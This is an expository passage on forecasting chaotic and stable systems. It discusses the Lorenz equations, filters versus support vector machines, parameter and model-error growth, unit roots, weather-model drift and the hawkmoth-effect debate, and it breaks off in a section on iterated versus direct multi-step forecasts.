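Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, studied three equations for convection, the circulation that starts when a layer of fluid is much warmer at the bottom than at the top:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(r − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − bz

Here x is proportional to the strength of the circulation and y to the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, while z describes how far the temperature profile from bottom to top departs from a constant gradient. The parameter σ depends on the fluid, r on the temperature difference that drives the circulation, and b on the shape of the circulating cells. All three parameters are positive, and b cannot exceed 4.

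When r is above 1, the fluid can circulate steadily in either direction. These two states are called rest points because x, y and z stay constant there, at x = y = ±√(b(r − 1)) and z = r − 1. Knill, in *The Lorenz System*, explains that if σ is larger than b + 1, the rest points are stable until r reaches

r* = σ(σ + b + 3) / (σ − b − 1)

With σ = 10 and b = 8/3, the threshold is 24.74. Lorenz chose r = 28, slightly above it. The state then circles one rest point in widening loops, crosses to the other, and keeps switching between them at irregular intervals. His calculation used steps of 0.01 time units, and over the first 6,000 steps z peaked about every 72 steps.

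Lorenz also described a way to forecast this system from data. He plotted each peak of z against the one after it and found that each peak almost exactly determined the next. Someone who had never seen the equations could therefore use the plot to predict future peaks, with accuracy limited by the plot and the latest measurement. His record contained no measurement noise, which makes the pattern much easier to find.

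### Six versions of the system

Bornn and colleagues added noise to the Lorenz equations and changed the parameters between versions. The standard deviations for systems 3 to 6 follow from the noise distributions they specify.

| System | σ | b | r | Shape of observation noise | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.67 | 28 | Gaussian | 0.80 |
| 2 | 8.13 | 0.53 | 35.23 | Gaussian | 1.13 |
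| 3 | 12.18 | 0.52 | 13.14 | Uniform | 0.29 |
| 4 | 4.82 | 0.63 | 20.09 | Mixture of two Gaussians | 0.41 |
| 5 | 3.34 | 0.54 | 23.49 | Mixture of Gaussian and uniform | 0.24 |
| 6 | 9.57 | 3.04 | 27.32 | Laplace | 0.35 |

System 6 also has Gaussian process noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. In system 5, the observation noise has a mean of 0.12 instead of zero, which adds a small constant bias to the observations.

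For system 1, the filters had the true parameters, and the Gaussian filter also had the right noise. For the other five systems, they had to estimate σ, b and r. The filters always used the correct form of the equations, so the experiment does not measure the error from a wrong f. Only the noise assumptions were misspecified in the narrow sense.

For each system, Bornn and colleagues simulated a long series, set aside part of it as historical data and picked 1,000 random times to forecast from. The forecasters received the latest 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 or 1,000 observations and predicted the state 1, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 steps later. The measure of accuracy was RMSE.

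### How the two methods made their forecasts

Bornn and colleagues trained the support vector machines on 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 past values. They tuned them by cross-validation in four rounds, each time fitting every candidate to three quarters of the historical data and testing it on the remaining quarter. They tried 100 combinations of the penalty on complicated functions and the width of the bell-shaped weights. They chose the number of recent observations used for each forecast in the same way, up to a maximum of 20. Because this took so much computing, they repeated the experiment 100 times with the two shortest records, 10 times with the next two and 5 times with the two longest.

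The experiment used an unscented Kalman filter, which assumed Gaussian observation noise, and a particle filter, which assumed Laplace noise. When the parameters were unknown, each method ran one filter for the state and another for the parameters, and each filter used the other's latest estimate. The parameter estimates started at 10, 8/3 and 28, the true values for system 1. The Kalman method assumed a fixed noise standard deviation of 0.8 instead of estimating it.

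After the last observation, the filter took a single estimate of the state and ran the equations forward from it. This loses some accuracy even when the equations are exactly right. Anghel and Steinwart (2007), in *Forecasting the Evolution of Dynamical Systems from Noisy Observations*, measured this loss on a version of the logistic map whose state stays between −1 and 1, with observation noise of 0.05. The table gives the mean squared error of forecasts from a single noisy reading.

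| Forecast | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| True equation applied to the raw reading | 0.022 | 0.172 | 3.837 |
| True equation applied to the best estimate of the state | 0.017 | 0.079 | 0.261 |
| Best possible forecast | 0.017 | 0.077 | 0.208 |

The best forecast averages the outcomes of all the states that could have produced the reading. When the equation is nonlinear, this average differs from the outcome of the average state. Forecasting three steps ahead from the best single estimate of the state raises the error by 25% with one reading, or by 18% with two. The increase should be smaller for a filter that has located the state precisely, but a filter with few observations or wrong parameters cannot locate it that well.

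### When everything is known

On system 1, the filters beat the support vector machines, and their advantage grew with the forecast horizon. The Gaussian filter also beat the Laplace filter, which assumed the wrong noise distribution. Adding recent observations improved the filters' forecasts only slightly, because only the state remained to be estimated.

The support vector machines forecast no better from 20 recent values than from 5, but longer historical records improved their forecasts considerably. If one step was 0.01 time units, as in Lorenz's calculation, 500 values cover about seven loops around the rest points, while 16,000 cover more than 200, so a short record may contain few situations that closely resemble the present one.

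Anghel and Steinwart found recent values more useful when they forecast x with σ = 10, b = 8/3 and r = 28. For forecasts 5 steps ahead, the best number of recent values was about 9 with a record length of 800 and about 18 with a record length of 1,600. For forecasts 25 steps ahead, it rose only from 9 to 12. A longer record lets the method learn from more inputs, but a harder forecast reduces that benefit. Their observation noise was only 0.05, compared with 0.8 in system 1, so the two results do not contradict each other.

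### When the filter has to learn the parameters

On system 2, the filters forecast very well at short horizons when they had only a few recent observations. Bornn and colleagues attribute this to each filter starting its state estimate at the first observation, so the estimate has had little time to drift from the truth. As more observations arrived, learning the parameters made the state estimates less accurate, and the forecasts got worse. With more than about 600 observations, the filters estimated both the state and the parameters accurately, and forecast as well as the support vector machines or better.

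The wrong parameters do so little damage at first because the error they cause in one step is smaller than the typical measurement error. The filter starts with b = 2.67, five times the true value of 0.53, which makes z decay too fast. Suppose the system is at a rest point, where z should stay at 34.2. With a step of 0.01 time units, the wrong b lowers the forecast of z by about 0.7 in one step, compared with a typical measurement error of 1.13. After ten steps, the forecast is more than 6 too low.

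The filters' early success is therefore weak evidence for the value of the equations. The system barely moves over one short step, so repeating the latest reading as the forecast might also do fairly well. Bornn and colleagues did not include that forecast in their comparison.

The recovery point of 600 recent observations is also approximate, even for this system, because the experimental design includes no values between 100 and 1,000.

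The Laplace filter beat the Gaussian filter on system 2, although the noise really was Gaussian. The Gaussian filter assumed a noise standard deviation of 0.8 when the true value was 1.13, which means it assumed half the true variance. Bornn and colleagues think it did worse because this gave outlying readings too much influence. Their explanation is plausible, but the two filters also used different algorithms, and the particle version gradually reduced the random drift in its parameters to help them converge, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the noise assumption.

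### When the noise is wrong as well

On systems 3, 4 and 5, support vector machines with long historical records consistently beat both filters. Bornn and colleagues attribute this to the added error in the filters' noise assumptions. Only system 3 has the bounded noise that Steinwart and Anghel's theorem requires, so support vector machines also beat the filters on two systems, 4 and 5, that the theorem does not cover.

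For the Gaussian filter, the size of the noise was probably a more serious problem than its shape. The assumed variance was about 8 times the true one in system 3, 4 times in system 4 and 11 times in system 5. Overestimating the noise makes a filter correct its estimates of the state and parameters too slowly. On system 2, the assumed noise was instead too small.

### Process noise and a lucky start

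On system 6, the filters did better than the support vector machines when they had few recent observations, even though this system combined unknown parameters with process noise. Bornn and colleagues attribute this to the filters' starting values. The filters began with σ = 10, b = 2.67 and r = 28, and the true values were 9.57, 3.04 and 27.32. The starting values of σ and r were within 5% of the truth, and that of b was off by about 12%.

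As the filters received more observations, their estimates moved away from the true parameters and state, and their errors rose to roughly the support vector machines' average error. The support vector machines also got worse at short horizons when they used a larger number of recent values, probably because the extra inputs made the function harder to learn and added little useful information.

Bornn and colleagues conclude that support vector machines are the better choice for such a system if the historical record is long enough, unless the filter happens to start near the true values. With a record of moderate length, the filter may still be the better choice, because process noise makes the historical data less informative.

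They also suggest that, with process noise, the observations contain very little information about the parameters. That would explain why the estimates failed to improve, but not why they got so much worse. If a filter correctly accounts for how little information the data contain, its estimates should stay near their starting values. The decline suggests that these filters adjusted the parameters to fit noise. A forecaster with good reason to trust the starting values could have limited the decline by allowing the parameters to change less.

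### What happens from worse starting values

Bornn and colleagues tested the starting parameter values separately on system 1, with the correct noise. They moved σ up or down by 2, r by 3 and b by 1, choosing each direction at random, and then repeated the test with changes two, three, four and five times as large. They measured the squared error of the parameter estimates, averaged over the three parameters, which gives a starting error of 4.7 for the smallest changes and 117 for the largest.

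The estimates improved almost steadily when the starting values were near the true values. When they were farther away, the average error fell at first but began to rise after about 200 observations. A few failed runs caused this rise, while most runs still converged. In one failed run, two of the parameters stayed constant while the third rose and fell regularly. Bornn and colleagues suggest that the filter had settled on a different attractor (a set of long-run states) close to the true one.

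The average error hides this split. Suppose 97 of 100 runs end with an error of 0.01 and the other three with an error of 50. The average is then about 1.5, which is far from the error of any single run. A forecaster would learn more from the share of runs that failed and the typical error of the rest.

Some of the starting values were also impossible. From the third level on, about half the runs began with a negative b, which makes z grow by itself instead of decaying. At the fifth level, about half began with σ = 0, which prevents x from changing. A forecaster who knows the physics would rule out such values, so the failure rate at these levels may be higher than in practice. The test still shows that a filter can fail to learn the parameters even when its equations and noise are correct, and that there may be no sign of this in the first 200 observations.

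As a precaution, a forecaster can run several filters from different starting values and compare how well they predict the next observations. If the filters disagree about the parameters, that is evidence that some of them have not converged.

### Whether the comparison was fair

A filter had at most 1,000 observations from which to learn the parameters and locate the state, while a support vector machine could learn from 16,000 past values and then use up to 20 recent ones. The experiment therefore compares having the equations and a short record against having only a record, possibly a much longer one. A city engineer with both a traffic model and years of records would use the records to estimate the model's parameters. On system 2, about 600 observations were enough for the filters to match or beat the support vector machines, so filters might also have done better on the other systems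 with a longer record. But a longer record would not help a run that had settled on the wrong parameters.

The tuning was unequal too. The support vector machines' settings were chosen from 100 combinations, but the Gaussian filter kept the same noise setting on every system. Its forecast errors could have revealed that this setting was too high on system 3. Once the filter had located the state, the average squared gap between its predictions and the readings would have been little more than 0.08, but the noise setting implied at least 0.64. A forecaster who noticed this could have lowered the assumed noise without any historical data.

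The systems also differ in several ways at once. The table compares the initial parameter error, measured as in the previous test, with the error in the Gaussian filter's assumed noise. It also gives the stability threshold from the formula above.

| System | Squared error of starting parameters | Assumed noise variance divided by true variance | r | Threshold r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 28.00 | 24.7 |
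| 2 | 20 | 0.5 | 35.23 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 77 | 7.7 | 13.14 | 17.9 |
| 4 | 31 | 3.8 | 20.09 | 12.8 |
| 5 | 23 | 11.1 | 23.49 | 12.8 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 5.1 | 27.32 | 27.0 |

Between systems 2 and 3, the parameters change, the noise changes in both shape and size, and the filter starts much further from the truth. The filter performs worse on system 3, and any of these changes could be the cause. To measure the effect of the noise alone, one would have to vary the noise while keeping σ, b, r and the starting values the same.

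The results for System 6 suggest that the starting values matter a great deal. The assumed noise variance was five times too large, but the filters still forecast well from a few observations because their parameters were nearly right.

The case for historical data depends largely on the results for the longest records, which are the least certain. An average over 5 repetitions has a standard error of 45% of the standard deviation between repetitions, compared with 10% for an average over 100. Five may be enough if support vector machines trained on different long records perform similarly. But the experiment also uses only one set of parameters for each system, and more repetitions would not show whether the same method performs best with other parameters.

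Bornn and colleagues do not state the length of a time step, so it is unclear how far ahead their longest forecast reaches. If a step was 0.01 time units, 50 steps would cover less than one loop around a rest point, and with the parameters of system 1, small errors would grow on average by a factor of only about 1.6. Longer steps would make the 50-step forecast a much harder test.

### The third system may come to rest

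System 3 has r = 13.14, well below the threshold of 17.9, so both rest points are stable. The system may therefore stop changing, which would make it very easy to forecast from historical data.

Chaos is still possible below the threshold. The next table shows what happens as r increases with σ = 10 and b = 8/3, as described in *Kneadings, Symbolic Dynamics and Painting Lorenz Chaos. A Tutorial* (Barrio, Shilnikov and Shilnikov, 2012).

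| r | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | No circulation |
| 1 to 13.9 | Settles at a rest point |
| 13.9 to 24.06 | Can be chaotic for a time, then settles |
| 24.06 to 24.74 | Stays chaotic or settles, depending on the starting state |
| 24.74 to about 31 | Chaotic |

The temporary chaos can last a long time. In *Preturbulence*, Kaplan and Yorke (1979) ran simulations at r = 23 from many starting states. In the runs that did not settle almost at once, the state switched sides well over 100 times on average before settling. The time a run had already been chaotic did not help predict how much longer the chaos would last.

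System 3 has a different σ and b, so the boundaries in the table may differ for it. With the standard values, however, lasting chaos below the threshold occurs only when r is within about 3% of it, and r in system 3 is 27% below the threshold. System 3 therefore probably settles eventually.

Near a rest point, the oscillations in system 3 halve in size about every 10 time units. If a step is 0.01 time units, a series of 16,000 steps is long enough for them to halve 15 times, which would leave almost nothing except observation noise. A support vector machine would only have to learn a constant, and averaging 20 readings would estimate that constant with a typical error of 0.06.

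The filter would have a harder task because it starts with parameters for a chaotic system. At the true rest point, where x and y are 2.51 and z is 12.14, the model with those parameters predicts that y will rise by 0.37 and z will fall by 0.26 in the next step. The filter could eventually correct r and b from the readings, since z = r − 1 and x² = b(r − 1) at rest, but not σ, which has no effect when x and y are equal and constant.

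If historical data gave better forecasts on such a system, that would be weak evidence about forecasting chaos. Systems 4 and 5 are better tests because r is well above their thresholds, so they cannot settle at either rest point. But they may still not be chaotic, since Knill lists ranges of high r in which the Lorenz system repeats a single loop. Bornn and colleagues say that the results for systems 4 and 5 resemble those for system 3, but of the three, they plot the errors only for system 3.

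## Errors at short and long horizons

A modeling error that barely affects the next value can ruin a forecast 50 steps ahead or disappear by then, depending on the system. Small differences shrink in a stable system, last in a persistent one and grow in a chaotic one. The Lorenz experiment covered horizons from 1 to 50 steps but only one set of equations, so its ranking of methods at each horizon may not carry over to other systems.

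### Stable systems

Suppose the true process is

x(t) = 0.9 x(t−1) + noise of variance 1

where x is the distance from a long-run average. The best forecast h steps ahead is 0.9^h times the current value. A forecaster who estimates the coefficient as 0.95 multiplies by 0.95^h instead. The table gives both forecasts as a percentage of the current value. The last column is the average rise in mean squared error over that of the best forecast.

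| Steps ahead | Forecast with 0.9 | Forecast with 0.95 | Difference | Rise in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 95 | 5 | 1.3% |
| 13 | 25 | 51 | 26 | 7.2% |
| 50 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 0.5% |

The gap between forecasts made with the right and wrong coefficients widens at first because each step multiplies by the wrong coefficient again. It later closes because both forecasts return to the average. Parameter error therefore distorts forecasts most at a middle horizon, which comes sooner in systems that return to the average faster. With coefficients of 0.5 and 0.55, the gap peaks after two steps.

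The duck forecast follows the same pattern. Starting from a population of 20 thousand, the earlier forecast with poor parameter estimates is 2.5 thousand too high after one year, 10.7 thousand after four and 0.7 thousand after ten. The population levels off at 100 thousand under both sets of parameters, so the forecasts converge.

An error in the estimated long-run average has more effect at longer horizons. In the autoregression, 10% of that error enters the forecast at one step, 75% at 13 steps and over 99% at 50. The forecaster who did not know that the ducks had lost habitat is off by about 10 thousand after one year and by twice that in the long run. At distant horizons in a stable system, a good estimate of the average therefore matters more than a good model of how the system returns to it.

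### Trends and unit roots

Some series have no average to return to. If the coefficient in the autoregression is exactly 1, the series is a random walk, and every shock shifts all later values. Econometricians say such a series has a unit root. A forecaster who assumes a unit root models the changes from step to step rather than the values.

If the true coefficient is φ, which is below 1, a forecaster who assumes a random walk predicts that the series will stay at its current value. This multiplies the best possible mean squared error by

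2 / (1 + φ^h)

With φ = 0.95, the RMSE is 1% too high at one step, 12% too high at 10 steps and 38% too high at 60. The excess approaches 41% as the horizon grows, because the ratio of mean squared errors approaches 2. At long horizons, the current and future values are nearly uncorrelated and vary around the average with the same variance, so their difference has about twice that variance.

*Forecasting unstable processes* (2006) measures how imposing a unit root affects forecast error when the forecaster also has to estimate the other coefficients. Its simulated processes pass noise through three autoregressions in turn, two with a coefficient of 0.5 and a third with a coefficient that varies between experiments. Each of 1,000 simulated series had 400 values, of which at least 300 were available for fitting. The table shows how much the RMSE changed when the forecaster imposed a unit root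 instead of estimating all three coefficients freely.

| Third coefficient | 1 step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +5% | +41% | +46% | +55% |
| 0.95 | +1% | +9% | +20% | +46% |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0 | +1% | +10% |
| 1 (a true unit root) | 0 | −2% | −3% | −3% |

Wrongly imposing a unit root raised the forecast error by up to 55%, while failing to impose a true one raised it by less than 4% at any horizon. When the true coefficient is 1, an unrestricted estimate from 300 observations is usually so close to 1 that the forecast hardly drifts back towards an average. With 50 observations the estimate could be further from 1, so the gap between the two mistakes may be smaller in short series. Leaving out one of the three lags, without imposing a unit root, never raised the error by more than about 6%.

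The same paper compares both assumptions on six quarterly series from Taiwan. Imposing a unit root reduced the error for the exchange rate by about 5% one quarter ahead and by over 30% at 20 quarters. For wholesale prices, it raised the error by 2% at one quarter and by 42% at 20. The individual figures are uncertain because each series provided only about 20 overlapping forecasts at the longest horizon, but in both cases the effect was larger at the longer horizon.

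A trend adds another lasting error. Suppose a random walk also rises by a fixed amount at each step, and the forecaster estimates that amount from n past changes. The error in the estimate enters the forecast once for every step, so the mean squared error h steps ahead is

h σ² (1 + h/n)

where σ² is the noise variance. With 50 past changes, estimating the trend adds 2% to the squared error at one step but doubles it at 50. The 1/n rule for the cost of a coefficient holds here only for the next step.

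### How model error grows in a chaotic system

One equation can describe small errors in all these systems. Let e be the forecast error, λ the rate at which the system magnifies it, and m the steady push from a model whose equations are slightly wrong:

e′ = λe + m

Here e′ is the rate of change of e. To solve the equation, let u = e + m/λ. Since m/λ is constant, u′ = e′ = λe + m = λu, so u grows exactly exponentially. If the starting error is e₀, the error at time t is therefore

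e(t) = (e₀ + m/λ) e^(λt) − m/λ

In a chaotic system, λ is positive and the last term soon becomes negligible. The wrong equations then have the same effect as an additional starting error of m/λ. If λ is negative, the starting error decays and the total error settles at m/|λ|. If λ is zero, the error is e₀ + mt, which grows linearly, as it does with a wrong trend.

The table splits the error into its two parts for a starting error of 0.01 and a push of 0.009 per time unit.

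| System | Cause of the error | After 1 time unit | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, λ = −0.9 | Starting state | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| | Wrong equations | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| Persistent, λ = 0 | Starting state | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| | Wrong equations | 0.009 | 0.027 | 0.045 |
| Chaotic, λ = 0.9 | Starting state | 0.025 | 0.149 | 0.900 |
| | Wrong equations | 0.015 | 0.139 | 0.890 |

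The chaotic rate of 0.9 is close to that of the Lorenz system with its usual parameters. At this rate, knowing the starting state ten times as precisely extends the forecast by ln(10)/0.9, or about 2.6 time units, which is long enough for the state to make three or four loops around a rest point. The gain is much smaller if the equations are also wrong. The next table gives the time until the error reaches 1.

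| Starting error | Perfect equations | Wrong equations, m/λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| 0.001 | 7.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.0001 | 10.2 | 5.1 |

With the wrong equations, cutting the error in the starting state tenfold extends the forecast by 0.7 time units, and a second tenfold cut adds only 0.1. Once e₀ is well below m/λ, only better equations can extend the forecast much further.

The formula applies only while errors are small, and it treats the growth rate and the push as constant. In a system with several variables, the growth rate changes along the path and the push changes direction. *Model error in weather forecasting* (Orrell, Smith and colleagues, 2001) derives the general version, which replaces λ with a matrix that varies with the state and m with a varying vector. A push that keeps changing direction partly cancels itself, so the estimate m/λ can be much too high.

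Orrell and colleagues illustrate the effect with two Lorenz systems, a true system with r = 28 and a model with r = 28.1. They started the model from 500 points within 0.01 of the true state. After 0.04 time units, some runs were still within 0.01 of the true path, but after 0.08, none were. The error in r adds 0.1x to the rate of change of y, so at x = 8 it shifts y by about 0.06 in 0.08 time units, six times the 0.01 limit. This happened long before chaos could have magnified the starting errors much.

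### Model error in weather forecasts

Chaos makes it hard to find the cause of a bad weather forecast, because errors from the model and from the starting state grow together. Forecasters also use the term "model error" in several senses. *Model error in weather and climate forecasting* (Allen, Kettleborough and Stainforth) concentrates on the combined effect of imperfections that remain because observations or understanding are incomplete, or because they are part of the model's structure.

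Orrell and colleagues separated the two causes by running many short forecasts with the model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They restarted each one from the analysis, the centre's best estimate of the state of the atmosphere, so that starting errors had little time to grow. They then added the errors of successive short forecasts as vectors and called the total the drift. They measured its size by combining wind and temperature errors north of 30°N, expressed in energy units.

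The drift averaged 315 units over one day and about 574 over three. It grew roughly with the square root of time because the errors on consecutive days were almost at right angles. If they had all pointed in the same direction, the drift would have reached 945 units after three days. The drift closely matched the errors of ordinary forecasts out to three days, and Orrell and colleagues concluded that model error dominated over that period. Assuming that displacements from the true path double every 2.5 days, they estimated that after five days the magnified displacements would contribute about as much to forecast error as the drift.

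They also estimated how long any run of the model could stay close to the analysis. A run can offset some of the drift by starting on the opposite side of the true state, so that the drift carries it across. At best, its error then stays within half the drift. Forecasters typically changed the model's starting state by 45 units, and by this estimate a run could stay within that distance of the true state for only about four hours.

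The ordinary forecasts behind this result came from only five starting dates in the winter of 1999–2000. The result also depends on the measure used. For a narrower one, the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, the square-root curve usually dominated for only about a day. The analysis also contains errors and depends partly on the model, so some of the drift may come from a wrong estimate of the atmosphere. Orrell and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model could therefore produce a similar curve.

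In a second experiment, a detailed weather model served as the truth and two coarser models forecast it, so the true state was known exactly instead of being estimated by an uncertain analysis. A computer search for the best starting state still left errors of 114 and 82 units after two days. The search may have missed better starting states, and the coarse models made some errors while adjusting to the detailed model's fields. Even so, this is stronger evidence that the starting state was not the main problem.

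Other researchers had found that forecast skill sometimes depended more on the starting state than on the choice of model. Orrell and colleagues answer that two models can agree because they share the same mistakes. Models can also disagree badly, as they later did over Hurricane Sandy. According to Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg's *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017), the European model predicted seven to ten days ahead that the storm would strike New York, while an American model predicted over the same lead times that it would head out to sea.

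Model error can be hard to correct even when it is known to be large. Orrell and colleagues found that the drift was slightly similar on consecutive days, which suggested subtracting 8% of the previous day's drift from each one-day forecast. This correction reduced the error by only 0.33%.

### Why a correct chaotic model can lose to the average

Even with perfect equations, a single run of a chaotic model eventually forecasts worse than the long-run average. Let σ² be the variance of the true series. A run from the correct model has the same mean and variance, and its correlation ρ with the true series falls from nearly 1 to 0 as the horizon grows. The mean squared error of the run is

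σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ² (1 − ρ)

A forecast of the average has a mean squared error of σ² at every horizon. The run is therefore more accurate than the average while ρ is above 0.5 and less accurate once ρ falls below that. When ρ reaches zero, the run's mean squared error is twice that of the average, and its RMSE is about 41% higher. Hartig and Dormann use this argument to explain the long-range advantage of the biased population models.

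The logistic map with r = 4 is a convenient example because its long-run distribution is known exactly, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.354. At long horizons, forecasting the mean gives an RMSE of 0.354, while a single run of the correct map gives 0.5.

Averaging many runs from slightly different starting states removes almost all of this penalty. At long range, the runs are unrelated to each other and to the truth, so the average of N runs has a mean squared error of

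σ² (1 + 1/N)

At long range, averaging ten runs gives an RMSE 5% above that of the long-run average, and averaging 50 reduces the excess to 1%. At shorter range, the runs' forecasts still partly match, and averaging keeps what they share while cancelling much of the rest. The √2 penalty is therefore a reason not to use a single run as a point forecast, but it does not justify abandoning the equations.

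In the logistic example, the average of many runs stays close to 0.5, but the real population almost never does, so the average is not a realistic future. A manager who needs the chance that the population will fall below 0.1 can estimate it from the fraction of runs that do so. This works only if the spread of the runs matches the real uncertainty, and with a wrong model the two can differ long before the forecasts become uninformative.

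### Can a small flaw ruin a probability forecast?

In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argue that structural error limits prediction more severely than chaos does. A forecaster with perfect equations can handle an uncertain starting state by forecasting probabilities, but probabilities from a wrong model can be misleading. Frigg and colleagues call this the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect, the popular name for sensitivity to the starting state.

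Frigg and colleagues use the example of a fish population in a pond. The forecaster uses the logistic map with r = 4. The true map has a slightly different formula, and from the same population, the two maps' predictions of the next value differ by at most 0.005. Frigg and colleagues ran both maps from the same 1,024 starting values and divided the range from 0 to 1 into 32 equal intervals to compare the resulting distributions. The two distributions overlapped well after two and four steps. After eight, they did not overlap at all, so the forecaster gave almost no probability to what would happen. They repeated the comparison with 2,048 sets of starting values. After eight steps, the forecaster's probabilities were roughly right in only about a quarter of cases, and in almost half they were about as wrong as in the first example.

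The error equation explains why the forecast fails between four and eight steps. On average, this map doubles small errors at each step, so a push of 0.005 per step adds up to about 0.005 × (2⁴ − 1) = 0.075 after four steps, a little more than two of the 32 intervals. After eight steps, the same calculation gives 1.3, which is more than the whole range. These figures are rough because the push is usually smaller than 0.005 and the growth varies.

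Even the four-step forecasts were not good enough for setting odds. Frigg and colleagues imagined a casino that offered bets on them, with payouts equal to one divided by the forecast probability. Gamblers who knew no more than the casino won heavily, because some outcomes with tiny forecast probabilities happened fairly often. Starting with £1 million, the casino went bankrupt within 40 rounds in all 2,048 repetitions. In the original example, capping payouts at five times the stake stopped all nine gamblers from making money. The casino survived only by offering worse odds than its model implied, as an insurer might charge more because it distrusts its model.

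Frigg and colleagues then use the idea of structural stability to argue that the problem is general. A system is structurally stable if small enough changes to its equations only slightly change its overall pattern of paths. Stephen Smale proved in 1966 that some systems cannot be approximated by structurally stable ones. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a nonlinear model for quantitative prediction should first show that it is structurally stable.

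Nabergall and colleagues accept that model error often dominates weather forecasts, but they reject this generalisation for several reasons:

- A system fails to be structurally stable if even one model in every neighbourhood of it behaves differently. Most nearby models may still forecast well.
- The difference can be in the shape of the paths and need not produce a large forecast error. The solar system lacks structural stability, yet astronomers predict it very accurately.
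- Smale's result does not give the probability that a particular model is unstable. A set can be spread throughout a space and still make up none of its volume, as the fractions do among the real numbers.
- The usual definition applies only to maps that can run backwards. The logistic map cannot, since populations of 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84.

These objections seriously weaken the argument from structural stability, but the problem in the fish example remains, because it follows from the error equation without any theorem about stability.

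Nabergall and colleagues also object that the example is atypical. They argue that a small difference after one step is too weak a test of similarity, because almost any function becomes close to zero when multiplied by a small enough number. A modeller could therefore add terms that describe quite different physics and still pass the test. This is a good reason to doubt that real model errors resemble the one in the pond. But the growth of a forecast error depends on the size of the error the model adds at each step along the true path, not on how similar the formulas look, so the one-step difference still matters for prediction.

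The starting uncertainty and m/λ grow at the same rate, so the effect on the forecast depends on their relative size. If m/λ is much larger, the whole set of runs moves away from the truth before it spreads out, as in the pond. If it is much smaller, the spread from the starting states covers the shift, and the probabilities stay roughly right until they become uninformative. The weather model of 2001 seems to have been in the first situation, since its average drift over six hours was 138 units, three times the typical change to its starting state. In response, forecasters can add random disturbances to the model, which also widens intervals that would otherwise be too narrow at long range.

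Frigg and Smith replied in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (2022) that the criticisms fail. They restated their claim for models with structurally unstable dynamics, where they say structural error sets limits in principle on useful probability forecasts. Nabergall and colleagues instead want evidence for each model and decision. Their position fits the error equation better, because the size of the push from model error and the rate at which errors grow differ from system to system. But it requires forecasters to produce that evidence by comparing past probability forecasts with what happened.

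### Losing the path but keeping the statistics

Many uses of a model require only statistics over a long period, not the state on a particular date. A climate scientist may want the average rainfall of a decade, which a model can get right even if it places every storm on the wrong day. In the fish example, the two distributions looked similar again after 16 and 32 steps, because by then neither depended on the starting state and the two maps had nearly the same long-run distribution. The forecast therefore gave a reasonable estimate of the share of weeks with few fish, although it was useless for predicting a particular week.

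The two Lorenz systems of Orrell and colleagues probably behave in the same way. Raising r from 28 to 28.1 soon puts the model on a different path from the true system, but it moves the rest points by less than 0.4%. Long-run averages should therefore stay close to the true ones, although the small shift in the rest points does not prove that they do.

Small flaws in a model can also change its long-run behaviour completely. The logistic map is chaotic at r = 3.82, but at r = 3.84 it settles into a cycle of three values, about 0.15, 0.49 and 0.96. A 0.5% change in one parameter turns an irregular population into one that repeats every three years. Frigg and colleagues warn that similar equations need not have similar long-run distributions, and that the recovery in their example might not occur elsewhere.

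Nabergall and colleagues report that, in climate modellers' experience, small changes to a parameter usually have little effect on a model's climate, even though each version of the model is chaotic. The exceptions they give mostly involve missing or different physics. For example, a model without the chemical reactions on clouds high above the poles would not have produced the ozone hole from any starting state. Some models also predict that warming will make the Atlantic's overturning circulation collapse, while others with similar ocean mixing do not.

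Climate projections are also harder than the pond because the long-run distribution itself changes as the planet warms. Matching the present climate is therefore only partial evidence that a model will respond correctly to warming. *Missing the Forest for the Fish* (2022) argues that the case against climate models rests on an analogy with examples like the pond, and that important differences weaken that analogy. One such difference may be what the forecaster is asked to predict. Frigg and colleagues most strongly criticise detailed projections, such as the temperature of the hottest day in central London in 2080, from a British project that offered daily series on a 5-kilometre grid. Nabergall and colleagues agree that regional projections are particularly difficult, but they blame poorly understood processes and coarse maps of the Earth's surface rather than a general law about nonlinear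 models.

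## Repeating a one-step model or fitting one model per horizon

Much of the error growth described so far happens because a forecaster applies the same imperfect one-step model repeatedly. The forecaster can instead fit a separate model for each horizon. Statistical theory has tended to favour separate models, but the largest test on economic data found that repeating one model usually works better. Differences in how much data the forecaster has explain most of this disagreement.

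### Three ways to forecast several steps ahead

Suppose an economist has monthly unemployment rates and wants to predict the rate in six months. For an iterated forecast, the economist fits a model that predicts the next month's rate, then feeds each prediction back in as if it were an observation until the forecast reaches month six. For a direct forecast, the economist regresses the rate six months later on present and past rates and predicts month six in one step. A twelve-month direct forecast needs a separate regression.

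The economist could also keep the one-step model but choose the coefficients that give the smallest total error when the model runs for several months, rather than the smallest error one month ahead. Researchers call this training on a multi-step loss, where the loss is the quantity that the fitting minimises. One model still covers every horizon, with no more coefficients than before.

### The two-lag example at longer horizons

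The earlier two-lag process shows what the choice involves:

y(t) = 0.5 y(t−1) + 0.3 y(t−2) + noise of variance 1

The best one-step forecast that uses only the latest value multiplies it by a coefficient of 0.714. An iterated two-step forecast does this twice, multiplying the latest value by 0.714², or 0.510.

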